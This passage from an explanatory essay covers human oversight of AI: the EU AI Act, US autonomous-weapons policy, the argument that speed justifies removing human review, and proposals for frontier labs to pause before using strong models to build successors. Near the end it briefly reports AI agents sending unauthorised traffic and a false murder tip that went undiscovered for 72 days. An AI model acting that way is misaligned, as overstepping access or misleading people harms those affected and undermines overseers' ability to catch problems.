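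The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The hospital's security software would probably fall outside Article 14 even then, because the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components.

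Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14's view of oversight as simplistic because it does not distinguish a person who can only press stop from one who shapes the decision. The criticism is fair, since a stop button would satisfy part of the article even if nobody had time to press it. But the article also requires *effective* oversight, and a court could reasonably find that a button nobody can reach in time is not effective. Gaube and colleagues suggest filling the gap by separating three roles: correcting individual outputs in real time, looking for patterns over weeks and redesigning the system, and enforcing regulations, which the hospital's analyst cannot all do at night.

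American policy on autonomous weapons leaves more to commanders. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before switching a weapon on. The weapon then has what amounts to an action envelope, because it must finish its engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further input.

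The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they target objects, not people. It does not cover cyber weapons.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's actual standard, appropriate judgement, is looser. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, the Pentagon's technology chief stays closer to the directive's wording, calling for appropriate human judgement at every level.

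On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

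According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee has approved a draft law that would make the standard more specific. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and would set up a register of failures and near misses. The register would supply some of the uneventful cases that investigations of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg lacked.

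A written policy does not guarantee that projects will follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published answers from officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

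Other governments use different phrases for similar aims. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to appropriate judgement and care. Either phrase could cover a careful review or a 20-second glance, so the time and information a reviewer has matter more than the wording.

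### The argument over speed

Some people argue that anyone who keeps a human step will lose to a rival who leaves it out. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes this case mainly for computer defence. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first observed attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If software can repair a flaw in minutes but has to wait for a reviewer, attackers may exploit the flaw first. The article also argues that reviewers add little unless they repeat the machine's work, and that repeating it gives up the machine's speed.

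The dilemma leaves out checks that take less work than the original task. A reviewer can test a repair without rediscovering the flaw, or ask whether the repair would disrupt a ward. But the argument from speed is sound when a decision is needed before a person can understand the situation, as in the hospital at 3 a.m. It supports automatic isolation there because the harm from a mistake is limited and mostly reversible. A counter-attack on the suspected intruder would meet neither condition, however quickly the software could launch it.

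Military planners take the argument further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, under which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. The doctrine suggests that enemy advances and the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. When the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth similarly argued that war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

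The case for letting machines act without a human decision is much stronger for stopping an incoming missile than for choosing whom to attack, because the enemy sets the time limit only in the first case. If both sides remove the human step, neither keeps much of an advantage, and their machines may react to each other as trading programs did in the flash crash, but with no exchange to halt them or cancel the results.

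Others propose slowing the race between AI laboratories. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that the heads of leading laboratories said in September 2026 that AI was improving too fast and that no company could slow down alone. A laboratory that pauses may fall behind the others, so each moves faster than it thinks wise.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading laboratories would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

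According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. The objection has some force because Anthropic is a leading company and can afford assessments that a smaller rival might not. But the wait would apply first to whoever had built the strongest model, giving others time to catch up. A rule can also be necessary even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Competitors in other countries are a harder problem, since an American law would not make them wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei himself thought in September that broad international agreement was unlikely.

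The effect of a fixed wait would grow as AI speeds up research. If a laboratory takes nine months to build each generation of models and then waits three, it produces new generations 25 per cent less often than it would without the wait. If AI cuts the building time to three months, the same wait halves the rate. These figures assume that the laboratory cannot prepare the next model during the wait, though it probably could.

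It is uncertain whether 60 to 90 days would be long enough to find a serious problem. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip. A 60-day wait would have ended before then, and a 90-day wait would have helped only if someone had been looking.

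Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to name the person who can stop a system, test that power, and publish how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. They do not ask anyone to slow down, and a laboratory could take these steps without waiting for its rivals. The published times would also help lawmakers decide how long a required wait should be. If a proper check takes 120 days and the law requires a wait of only 90, a laboratory could legally use a model to help build its successor before the check was finished.
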